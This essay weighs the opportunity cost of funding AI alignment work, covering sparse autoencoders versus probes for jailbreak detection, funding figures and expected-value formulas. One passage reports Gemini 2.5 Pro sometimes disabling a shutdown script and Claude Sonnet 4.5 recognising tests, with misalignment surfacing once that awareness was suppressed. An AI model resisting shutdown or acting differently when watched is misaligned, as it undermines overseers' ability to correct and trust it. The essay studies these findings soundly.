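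The result for oversight is less damaging than it looks. A more capable model will answer more of QuALITY's questions correctly, but oversight researchers use them to test whether a weaker judge can reach the right answer with help. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers can hold the model constant in such experiments, but that others tend to drop these precautions once a benchmark becomes popular.

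Their models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined newer models on safety tests for AI agents. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on tests of misalignment and 0.26 on jailbreaks. Models from different developers could have similar capability scores but quite different safety scores. This suggests that safety depends a good deal on what a developer chooses to do, although only six developers had enough models for the same-developer comparison.

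*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, across 56 benchmarks, tests of the same ability tended to rank models in a similar order, while tests of the same safety property often did not. The paper doesn't conclude that the safety tests are bad, because a property such as fairness may have several parts. But a funder who pays for a higher score on one safety test shouldn't assume that models will do better on another with the same label.

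### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

A new tool is worth only what it adds to the tools people already have. Interpretability researchers learned this after spending a great deal of effort on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable features.

The tool has a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, one for each feature. Given a list of activations, it works out how strongly each feature is present, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

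rebuilt activations = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here z₁ is the strength of the first feature, and b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this as small as possible:

loss = squared error in rebuilding + λ × penalty for using many features

A larger λ produces shorter lists of features but less accurate reconstructions of the activations. Suppose a model's activations are (3, 1), and b is zero. If the direction (1, 0) stands for French text and (1, 1) stands for a question, the activations are 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). If all the other features are zero, a researcher could read this as a French question.

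But a different dictionary might rebuild the same activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), using just as few features. Accurate rebuilding therefore doesn't show that the tool has found the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

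Sparse autoencoders can still be useful without finding the true features, so a team at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the detectors on different requests with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

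A plain linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks, with an AUC above 0.99. A detector using a single understandable feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks, and training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team had expected detectors with only a few features to cope better with new jailbreaks, because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

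The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that some of the harmless examples were questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed such clues before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, the 2025 paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also detect problems of this kind.

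That paper also found no reliable gain from adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes. Newer designs have done little to change this. The one in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier autoencoders on a popular benchmark but is only marginally better across the 113 datasets from the 2025 study.

The same thing can happen when researchers try to control a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. A simple method, which adjusts the activations by the average difference between languages, scored 84.5, while the version that used autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions changed different layers, so the features may not be the only cause of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that some studies make autoencoders look better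 by comparing them with weak alternatives.

These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability as a whole, because the linear probes that beat them also read a model's activations. Smith and colleagues expected such probes to be useful for monitoring models with little compute, and Google has since deployed them against misuse. Smith's team gave less priority to autoencoders after the study, though it still thought they were useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

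### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025 the team had given up on nearly complete reverse-engineering of models. It would instead choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on present models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The team thought its progress in 2024 had been slow because it had measured how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations without knowing what a given level of accuracy would be good enough for.

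Simple methods sometimes worked very well. To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first, it always complied, so the team never needed to examine its activations.

In other cases, reading the activations did help. Anthropic's tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the activations from a single pair of prompts, used the difference to suppress this awareness, and found misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases. Nanda (2025) uses this example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods, since more complex ones did no better. Suppressing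 the awareness might have made the model behave worse, though the DeepMind team doubts it.

One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who insist on practical results may miss the most important discoveries. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

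The pragmatic approach makes the original dilemma worse for an outside funder. Interpretability research is more valuable when it solves practical problems, but it is also more attractive to companies. The team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it is free to pursue long-term goals. Even if that is right, Google already pays for the work, so a charity that funded more of the same would add less than the results suggest.

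### Which work needs outside money

The table sorts the main types of work by how likely companies are to do them without charitable or public money if alignment is easy. The ratings are judgements, because nobody can observe what companies would have done over the past few years without that money.

| Type of work | Would companies do it anyway? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods that users prefer, and AI code review | Almost certainly | Customers pay for the results |
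| Cheap misuse probes and detectors of invented facts | Probably | They cut costs and complaints |
| Practical interpretability on the newest models | Mostly | Companies employ the researchers and control access to the models |
| Protection against rare, severe harm to strangers | Partly | It depends on the law and the company's reputation |
| Measuring how often audits miss misaligned models | Partly | The results may be embarrassing |
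| Shared tests, open data and repeats of earlier experiments | Often not | Rivals get much of the benefit |
| Independent reviews | Rarely | A company can't supply its own independence |
| Theory and complete reverse-engineering | Rarely | Any payoff is distant, and everyone can use it |

Anthropic's 2023 essay implies nearly the opposite order, with new training methods first if alignment is easy. These methods may have the greatest total benefit in that case, but they are often economically valuable, as the company noted, which puts them at the top of the table, where outside money adds least.

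A project near the bottom of the table isn't necessarily worth funding, because companies also ignore research that doesn't work. The DeepMind team, for instance, was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made on complete reverse-engineering. Projects in the middle rows may be a better choice for many funders. Measuring how often audits fail, for example, is useful to every buyer of an AI system, and researchers can do much of it on open models without a company's permission.

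A project can also move up the table over time. In 2017 most researchers thought RLHF was impractical, so a donor who funded it probably bought several years of progress that no company would have paid for. By 2023 every large developer had a commercial reason to improve it, so the same donation would have added very little.

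## Comparing with other uses of the same people and money

According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He still wanted people to "do all the obvious things for alignment" and to watch for warning signs. But he thought existing tools would probably be enough, and that people could now turn to bigger problems.

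Whether people and money should go to alignment research depends on how much good they would do elsewhere. Suppose a charity has $10 million to spend on one of two projects. An alignment project would bring $19 million of benefits that nobody else would have produced, and a stockpile of masks for the next pandemic would bring $40 million. The alignment project's benefits are almost twice its cost, but they are $21 million less than the benefits of the masks.

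The comparison is fair only if the $40 million is a counterfactual figure too, which it isn't if a government was about to buy the masks anyway. Both figures also have to be estimates for a world where alignment is easy, which can change the ranking. For example, stopping a president from seizing power with an army of obedient AI systems matters more if AI systems do obey.

### What Garriga-Alonso would work on instead

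*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* lists its main candidates in no particular order: ending factory farming soon and preventing its spread, protecting the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that might be able to suffer), making sure that nobody becomes "God-Emperor Forever", and keeping economic incentives from destroying everything people value. If AI does nearly all the work, for instance, governments may stop depending on ordinary people as workers and taxpayers, and so have less reason to look after them. The paper also lists bioterrorism. It suggests that language models didn't help bioterrorists much at the time, but it supports more investment in biodefence.

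He left out health and poverty because he expects economic growth to solve both if power is spread widely after AI overtakes people. If it isn't, he thinks the sick and the poor will lose out whatever anyone does now. But a child who dies of malaria next year gains nothing from growth ten years later, so mosquito nets are still worth buying if alignment is easy, unless the growth is almost immediate.

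Garriga-Alonso told Evan Hubinger that alignment was on track partly because Anthropic was doing a great job, so Anthropic should keep going, "but the rest of us should go do something else". Hubinger agreed that present models were quite well aligned, but he was staying because he thought the problem was likely to get substantially harder.

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree mostly about how likely an easy world is. Hubinger's reason for staying in alignment research is good if the problem gets much harder, as he expects, but in an easy world default training keeps working and the problem never gets much harder. Nothing he said to Garriga-Alonso shows that alignment research would be more valuable than biodefence in that case, and he wasn't trying to show that.

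Garriga-Alonso's division of labour has a weakness even if alignment is easy, because independent reviews and other work that companies rarely do would stop if everyone outside the companies left. Better advice would be for outsiders to leave if Anthropic or Google would do their work anyway, and for evaluators to stay.

### Problems that aligned AI doesn't solve

Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2021 that the next thoughtful researcher shouldn't work on making alignment cheaper, easier or better. He didn't assume alignment was easy, but he thought a catastrophe could also come from a failure of coordination between many people and many AI systems. Suppose every farm in a valley has an aligned AI system that pumps as much water from the farm's well as the owner wants, and the valley runs dry. Better alignment wouldn't have helped, because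 every system did what its owner intended.

Paul Christiano objected that this came close to telling people not to work on alignment. Critch replied that he was talking about the next researcher, not the whole field. He thought almost everyone who worried about extinction from AI was working on alignment and almost nobody on coordination, so he could want the next researcher to work on coordination without thinking alignment research was useless.

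Christiano valued alignment work partly because making systems easier to align increases the chance that most systems in use are aligned, and gives misaligned ones less of a competitive advantage. He wasn't claiming that alignment was the most important thing to work on. His argument is strong if alignment is hard, but Critch's case is strongest if alignment is easy, because most systems are then aligned already.

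A broader argument is that AI can be aligned without making the future good. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that do what customers ask, and some requests are harmful or merely selfish. For example, an aligned assistant will help a chicken farmer fit more birds into a shed if asked. Small tasks are also easier to train for than large ideals, because a rater can tell a good poem from a bad one but can't easily score an attempt to create a just society.

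Whether aligned AI solves a problem depends partly on whether the people who control it want the problem solved. Most people want a cure for cancer, and AI companies can sell one. Far fewer people have a reason to spend money on reducing the suffering of farm animals, and a company that sells digital workers has a reason not to ask whether they suffer. It also depends on whether AI helps people solve the problem faster than it helps them make it worse. For example, a tool for designing vaccines may also help somebody design a virus.

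If aligned AI can soon do the work of thousands of scientists, it will find cures for diseases, and perhaps a cheap substitute for chicken, with little need for human researchers. This is a fair reason to put off work on problems that will stay the same in the meantime, but not work on who controls AI, because a ruler who has taken permanent power may not let anyone use AI to undo that.

Alignment research can also contribute directly to some of the alternatives. An audit that detects hidden loyalties makes it harder to seize power with AI, so a funder who wants to prevent a permanent dictatorship may end up paying for alignment research.

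### Where the people and money are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety that year, and another 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy. The same author had counted 300 and 100 in 2022. The organisations listed under interpretability had about 120 staff, and those under evaluation had about 100.

These figures are educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They leave out people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that the author had repeatedly revised figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher. Even so, Critch's 2021 complaint looks dated given this count. The field no longer consists almost entirely of people working on alignment, although policy work isn't the same as research on coordination.

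Funding has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, gives its figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving. For comparison, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) covers grants to highly cost-effective programmes that save and improve lives.

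| Funder and cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety, security and field-building | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| All 13 funders on Manifund's list, AI safety | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell, health and poverty | $418 million | May approach or exceed $1 billion |

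The totals for the 13 funders are sums of Manifund's estimates, and they count some money twice because one funder gave it to another. They also cover more than alignment. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure, and its programme includes defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people.

The next dollar usually does less good in a field that already has a lot of money. As a rough model, suppose that doubling a field's budget always does the same amount of good, G. Then

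good done by the next dollar ≈ G / current budget (up to a constant)

If the budgets are $1 billion for AI safety and $150 million for biosecurity, G has to be nearly seven times as large for AI safety for the next dollar to do as much good there. But others besides Coefficient Giving also fund biodefence. If governments and drug companies already spend $5 billion a year on the same problems, the biosecurity budget is the larger of the two, and the next dollar does more good in AI safety unless G is at least five times as large for biosecurity. So a funder needs to know how much others are spending before concluding that a cause is neglected.

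Some causes on Garriga-Alonso's list get very little from these funders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its $34 million that year to AI and 7% to biosecurity. In 2026 the fund added a separate round for animal welfare, worth $2–4 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has a private fund for digital minds, but Manifund found no live page for it and gives no total.

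A shortage of people may now limit alignment research more than a shortage of money does. Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff time is the main limit on doing more. In July 2026 it announced its largest AI safety grant yet, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If people are the main constraint, a small donor who moves $1 million from alignment to animal welfare does little harm to alignment research, because a larger funder can replace the money more easily than the field can replace an experienced researcher who leaves.

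Self-interest can easily bias arguments about where the next dollar or researcher should go. *What just happened?* warns that people can nearly always find some possible future in which their own research makes the difference, and that this has led to especially motivated reasoning inside AI companies. Garriga-Alonso makes a similar point about alignment researchers, whose jobs and importance depend on the problem looking big. Someone who has just quit is also tempted to reason this way, because they would like to have been right. A funder can reduce this bias by asking people who will not receive the money to make the comparison.

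### When the alternative is making AI more capable

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, writes that they came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models for users), the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable. Anthropic had already moved dozens of others in the months before. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI was also delaying the training of its next flagship model.

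A hundred people is about a sixth of the whole technical field as counted in 2025. That count included 40 people at Anthropic. Some of the hundred will protect models from theft rather than do alignment research, but this is still a very large change for one company to make in one step.

The opportunity cost of this move is unlike the cost of taking a researcher away from biodefence, because what Anthropic gives up is speed.

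| Work the researcher leaves | What is lost if alignment is easy | What is lost if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefence | Protection against pandemics | Protection against pandemics |
| Capability research | The benefits of AI come a little later | Probably nothing, since a delay gives people more time to prevent a catastrophe |

Moving people from capability research to alignment is a better hedge than moving them from biodefence, because if alignment is hard, the move both adds safety researchers and slows the technology they have to make safe.

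If alignment is easy, the delay can cause large losses. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that his father had died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later. If faster AI progress brings such cures sooner, more people will die if it is slowed. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because rivals would keep developing AI. If useful capabilities are delayed by the same amount, and advanced AI is worth $1 trillion a year, the delay costs the world roughly $5–8 billion, less the value of a few more days to prepare for misuse and disruption.

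That estimate covers the delay, and nobody has published a similar one for the reassignment. If alignment is easy, the reassignment could even speed things up by producing the better misuse filters that Anthropic wants before it releases new models. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

Critics who think alignment is hard find all this far too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. This objection doesn't apply if alignment is easy, but it shows how differently people value the same six weeks.

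A charity also can't use Anthropic's choice as a guide. The company can't easily move 100 pre-training engineers to work on chicken welfare, so its realistic choice was between capability and safety. A charity that can pay for either alignment or biodefence has to compare those two, and the benefits of slowing Anthropic down aren't relevant to that comparison.

### Skills that don't transfer

A researcher may do more good by staying in alignment even if another cause ranks higher in a comparison between causes. Suppose someone does $1 million of good a year in alignment, and could do $1.5 million a year in biodefence after two years of training in which they produce nothing. Switching would do more good over ten years ($12 million instead of $10 million) but less over five ($4.5 million instead of $5 million).

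It therefore matters how long people will keep doing such work. Coefficient Giving thinks AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years. If AI then takes over most research, long retraining won't be worthwhile, and researchers should prefer alternatives close to what they already do.

Some biodefence work uses skills that alignment researchers already have. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited work on classifiers that detect misuse, tests of whether AI can help experts create new pathogens, and regular attempts to get round AI companies' safeguards. It also covered measurements of how quickly open models are catching up on skills useful for biological weapons. A researcher who has built probes or alignment evaluations could start on these within weeks. The same request included respirators, air filters and disinfectant vapours, where experience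 with model activations doesn't help.

Interest matters as well as skill. In the 2021 discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah guessed that, for any one person, the choice between alignment and coordination mattered less than which one they found more interesting. Critch agreed emphatically. This point is weaker for a funder, who can choose among many applicants and doesn't have to persuade uninterested ones to switch fields.

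BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch full-time to AI safety or biosecurity, according to Manifund. An alignment researcher who wants to change fields could use one to move into biosecurity, but not into animal welfare.

### Money with conditions attached

Some funding is given for a specific purpose and can't be moved to another cause, even if everyone agrees that it should be. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025 to expand its research and build up the field (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), and it can't spend that on ending factory farming. Two American government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer universities about $1.5 million each for research on interpretability, control and related subjects. A university that thinks pandemics matter more can decline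 the money but can't spend it on pandemic research instead.

For someone who already holds a restricted grant, the opportunity cost is the value of the best other use the donor allows. A manager with $1 million for interpretability should compare interpretability projects with each other, and doesn't need to compare them with buying mosquito nets.

Donors have more freedom before they make a grant. Coefficient Giving, one of FAR.AI's main backers, also funds biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, and was expanding all of them in 2026. It can divide next year's money differently. Some funds cover several of the alternatives. In September 2026, the investor Jan Beckers launched a German fund with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It covers loss of control of AI as well as cybersecurity, biological weapons and concentration of power, so a grantee working on loss of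 control could move to any of the other areas without looking for a new donor.

### The cost of closing a field too early

If funders concluded that alignment was easy and were wrong, they would have to rebuild what they had closed. The time this takes depends on how fast the field can grow:

years to recover = ln(old size / reduced size) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. If funders cut the field from 600 people to 100, the field would need more than nine years to recover at that rate, or a little over four if it grew by 50% a year. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so more money later can't fully make up for a late start.

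Some research would recover faster than the rest. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes work that many people can do at once from work that has to happen in order. A hundred new staff can test a hundred models at the same time, and Anthropic's reassignment suggests that a company can find those staff quickly. Theory is slower because each idea depends on the one before. The essay argues that, in the worst case, completing a theory might take a new generation of researchers who grew up with it half-finished.

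The alignment methods that companies use would probably survive a cut in charitable funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that research directions are usually absorbed into others or go quiet, and rarely die. For example, work on modelling human preferences had its last separate milestone in 2017 but continued inside RLHF. Theory is more vulnerable because no product depends on it. Work on foundations and strategy had already fallen from 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

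Theory is probably the part of alignment research worth least if alignment is easy, and it would be the hardest part to rebuild if alignment is hard. But the risk of closing the field too early doesn't make the research more valuable if alignment is easy, because nobody would need to rebuild the field. Keeping a small group of theorists at work is insurance against alignment being hard, and a funder should weigh its cost against other ways of preparing for that.

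## Adding up the estimate with numbers

A funder who has judged what an alignment project would achieve, who else would do the work, and what else the money could buy can combine those judgements in one formula:

easy-world value = sum over all benefits of (amount at stake × share the research removes × chance that nobody else would have done it) − harm from faster AI development

In symbols, this is

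V = S₁r₁c₁ + S₂r₂c₂ + … + Sₙrₙcₙ − h

Here S₁ is the loss that the first benefit could reduce, such as the damage from AI-assisted fraud, r₁ is the share of that loss the research would remove, and c₁ is the chance that nobody else would have done the work. The last term, h, is the harm done if the research also speeds up AI, for instance by giving people less time to prepare for misuse.

If someone else would have done the work, but only later, c should also include the value of having the result sooner.

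All the numbers in the examples below are illustrative. They are in millions of dollars, and each option costs $1 million.

### A programme on misuse probes

Suppose a programme would improve probes that detect misuse, and the same probes would also catch some ordinary errors.

| | At stake | Share removed | Chance nobody else would do it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1.0 |
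| Reliability | 200 | 1% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Harm from faster AI | | | | −0.1 |
| Total | | | | 1.1 |

The chances in the fourth column are low because companies have commercial reasons to build such tools themselves. The programme returns slightly more than it costs, but if alignment is easy and the best alternative is a biodefence project worth 3, choosing the probes loses 1.9.

The formula slightly undervalues work that others would have funded, because a grant that replaces a company's money leaves the company with more to spend. GiveWell's example is a $10 million grant for a vaccine programme that a government would otherwise have funded. The grant's real effect is the lower-priority programme that the government funds instead. GiveWell began putting explicit numbers on this in 2017, and its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) values displaced government money at about 75% of what the same money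 would achieve through GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the grant for probes replaces money a company would have spent, and each dollar freed does 50 cents of good. That adds 0.4 and brings the programme to 1.5, still only half the value of the alternative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expects that counting freed money will rarely change an estimate by more than a factor of two.

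Faster AI development could change the total much more. At $1 trillion a year, getting advanced AI one minute sooner is worth about $1.9 million, enough to make up the programme's whole loss against the alternative. The examples leave this benefit out because nobody can tell whether a research grant brings AI forward by a minute, and because speeding up AI doesn't work as a hedge.

### The break-even probability

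A programme that loses to the alternative in an easy world may still be worth funding for what it does in a hard one. Let p be the chance of an easy world, L the programme's loss against the alternative in that world, and G its gain over the alternative in a hard world. The programme is worth funding when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G / (G + L)

If G is 8, the probe programme is worth funding as long as the chance of an easy world is below 8 / 9.9, or 81%. If the programme had no value in an easy world, L would be 3 and the limit would be 8 / 11, or 73%.

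The easy-world benefit therefore changes the decision only for a funder who puts the chance of an easy world between 73% and 81%. Below that range, the programme is the better choice even without the benefit, and above it, the alternative is better even when the benefit is counted. At 77%, the benefit turns an average loss of 0.47 into an average gain of 0.38.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending, calls this kind of limit a switching value. A funder who has one only needs to know whether the chance of an easy world is above or below it, not the exact chance.

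The limit depends heavily on the hard-world gain:

| Gain over the alternative in a hard world | Limit with no easy-world benefit | Limit with a benefit of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 34% |
| 8 | 73% | 81% |
| 100 | 97% | 98% |

With these figures for the programme and the alternative, the two limits differ by at most about 11 percentage points, whatever the hard-world gain. A funder can therefore learn more by improving the estimate of that gain than by debating whether the easy-world benefit is 1.1 or 1.3.

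The hard-world gain is also the least certain number. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In Gan's model of a leading AI company, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a safety limit allows without any safety research. Research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times to meet the limit. If each halving takes twice as much work as expected, the effort planned to meet the limit would leave the danger at about 7.5 times the limit.

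People also disagree about how likely an easy world is. *How hard a problem is alignment*, from early 2026, estimates that alignment work so far has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines reasonably safe and about 3.5 million for the Apollo programme and the rocketry that led up to it. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety but easier than Apollo, and that it is perhaps 10–20% done.

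The person-year figures are rough estimates by language models, and the share of the work already done is a guess. But someone who agrees that most of the work remains should put the chance of an easy world, in which default training is enough, well below 73%. That person should fund the probes in this example whether or not the probes would help in an easy world.

David Dalrymple is more optimistic. Transformer reported that he puts the chance of extinction at 5–8%. He could still put the chance of an easy world below 81%, because a hard world doesn't have to end in extinction. People might contain misaligned systems, for example, or stop building them. So he might still have reason to fund the probes.

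### Why middling difficulty may matter most

Extra alignment work can't prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen, and it may not be enough to prevent one that is almost certain. Some people therefore argue that it matters most when alignment is moderately difficult.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research while AI is advancing rapidly. Customers lose the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would have had in that period. In the model, the extra research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% or, for the same loss, from 25% to 14%.

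In both cases, the research roughly halves the hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. When the hazard is halved, the new chance of avoiding a catastrophe is the square root of the old one. For example, a 25% chance becomes 50%, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table applies this rule to an easier and a harder case that Gan didn't report.

| Chance of catastrophe without the extra research | Chance with it | Reduction in percentage points |
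|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 13% | 12 |
| 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 |

Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not an estimate of the real danger. The rule may also overstate the benefit of research in the last row, since research that halves the hazard of a moderately difficult problem may barely affect a very difficult one. Still, the table shows why a single figure for the hard-world gain can mislead. A funder who thinks alignment is either trivial or nearly impossible should use a smaller G than one who expects something in between, even if both put the chance of an easy world at 50%.

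### Independent audits

Suppose a programme of independent audits would help cautious buyers start using safe systems sooner. Waiting costs those buyers 150, the programme would remove 4% of that loss, and there is an 80% chance that nobody else would do the work:

150 × 4% × 80% = 4.8

This beats the alternative by 1.8 in the easy world, so a funder certain that alignment is easy should still choose the audits.

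Audits could still be a poor hedge. If misaligned models could fool the auditors, the programme might be worth nothing in a hard world, and choosing it would lose the 3 that the alternative offers. The audits would then be worth funding only if the chance of an easy world were above 3 / 4.8, or about 63%. They are a safe choice whatever the probability only if they are also worth at least as much as the alternative in a hard world.

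The easy-world result holds despite a fairly large error in any one input. The share removed could fall from 4% to 2.5%, or the chance that nobody else would do the work from 80% to 50%, before the audits were worth only as much as the alternative. But if two inputs were each a quarter lower, the audits' value would fall to 2.7, which is less than the alternative's.

The 4% is the hardest number to defend, because nobody knows how much work a good audit method would take. Cotton-Barratt suggests a formula for research problems of unknown difficulty:

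benefit per dollar ≈ (chance of success × yearly benefit) / (yearly spending × ln(m))

Here m is the multiple of today's total spending that success might require, and the chance of success is the chance of solving the problem by the time spending reaches that multiple. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposes that m is 100, the chance of success is 50%, the yearly benefit is $1,000 billion and yearly spending is $5 billion. That gives about $22 of benefit per dollar.

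If fusion might need 10,000 times today's total instead of 100 times, the estimate falls by half, to about $11. A funder can therefore be badly wrong about how hard a problem is and still get a usable estimate. The method tolerates much less error if the problem may have no solution, and it might be impossible to build a test that reliably exposes a deceptive model more capable than its auditors.

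The Green Book also warns against using one summary figure to compare proposals with different objectives. A funder choosing between audits and biodefence has to make some comparison of this kind, but a lead of 4.8 to 3 is too small to justify the choice by itself.

### What happens when others change their plans

Audits rank above the probe programme mainly because companies are less likely to pay for audits. The table changes only the chance that nobody else would do the work.

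| Situation | Probes | Audits | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would do either | 6.9 | 6.0 | 3 |
| The original examples | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Companies lose interest in misuse probes, so the chance rises from 20% to 60% | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3 |
| A law makes companies pay for audits, so the chance falls from 80% to 15% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3 |

Someone who ignored what companies would do anyway would rank the probes first, although they are the worst of the three. A funder who always chose audits to avoid this error would make the same kind of mistake after the law passed, because the audits would still be as useful but the funder's money would add little to them.

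Before renewing a grant, a funder should therefore ask again who else would pay for the work, especially if it seems to be succeeding, since success often attracts other funders.

### Common mistakes

The probe programme costs $1 million and brings $1.1 million of benefits, so it looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing. A proposal that lists its benefits but never names another use of the money makes the mistake of stopping at that comparison. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* puts a very high value on such a career, but mainly compares it with an ordinary academic one. When a reader mentioned biosecurity and AI policy, the essay's author replied, "Frankly I have no idea if they're more or less valuable".

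Experiments suggest that this mistake is common. In one, 75% of people said they would buy a DVD for $14.99, but only 55% did when the option not to buy mentioned keeping the money for other purchases. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments and found a real effect, though considerably smaller than the original study reported.

In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) tested 957 people, including international experts on priorities in health care. Participants acting as policymakers were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when reminded of other uses for the money. A reminder won't reverse most decisions, but it takes almost no effort. It may be especially useful in AI safety, because Tinghög argues in *The psychology of opportunity costs* that decision-makers rarely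 think openly about other uses of money when they aim to reduce a risk.

A funder can also count one benefit twice. Suppose an audit lets a hospital introduce a health assistant six months sooner, and this accounts for 2 of the audit programme's total of 4.8. If the funder adds another 2 for public trust because the same patients now use the assistant, the total rises to 6.8, even though the patients still get the assistant only six months sooner. When the same people appear under two headings, the funder may be counting one benefit twice.

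When a benefit is too uncertain to estimate, the Green Book suggests asking how large it would have to be to change the decision. A funder can do this instead of adding a generous figure at the end. For the probe programme to match the alternative, any effect on public trust would have to be worth 1.9, which is more than all the programme's other benefits together.

A field's famous successes make it easy to confuse average value with marginal value. Suppose a field's total spending has grown from $1 million to $128 million, and each doubling brought $100 million of benefits. The seven doublings brought $700 million, or about $5.50 per dollar spent. The next doubling will cost another $128 million and bring $100 million, or about 80 cents per dollar. A proposal that cites the value of RLHF, but not what the next $1 million would buy, is probably using the average.

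The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains why a reasonable first guess is that each doubling of spending brings the same gain. If nobody knows whether a problem will cost $10 million or $10 billion to solve, the cost is about as likely to fall between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. Each doubling then has roughly the same chance of solving the problem.

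*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* describes a common way to estimate the marginal value of working on a problem. It multiplies the good done by solving 1% of the problem, the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources, and the percentage by which one more dollar increases resources. The percentages cancel, leaving the good done by one more dollar.

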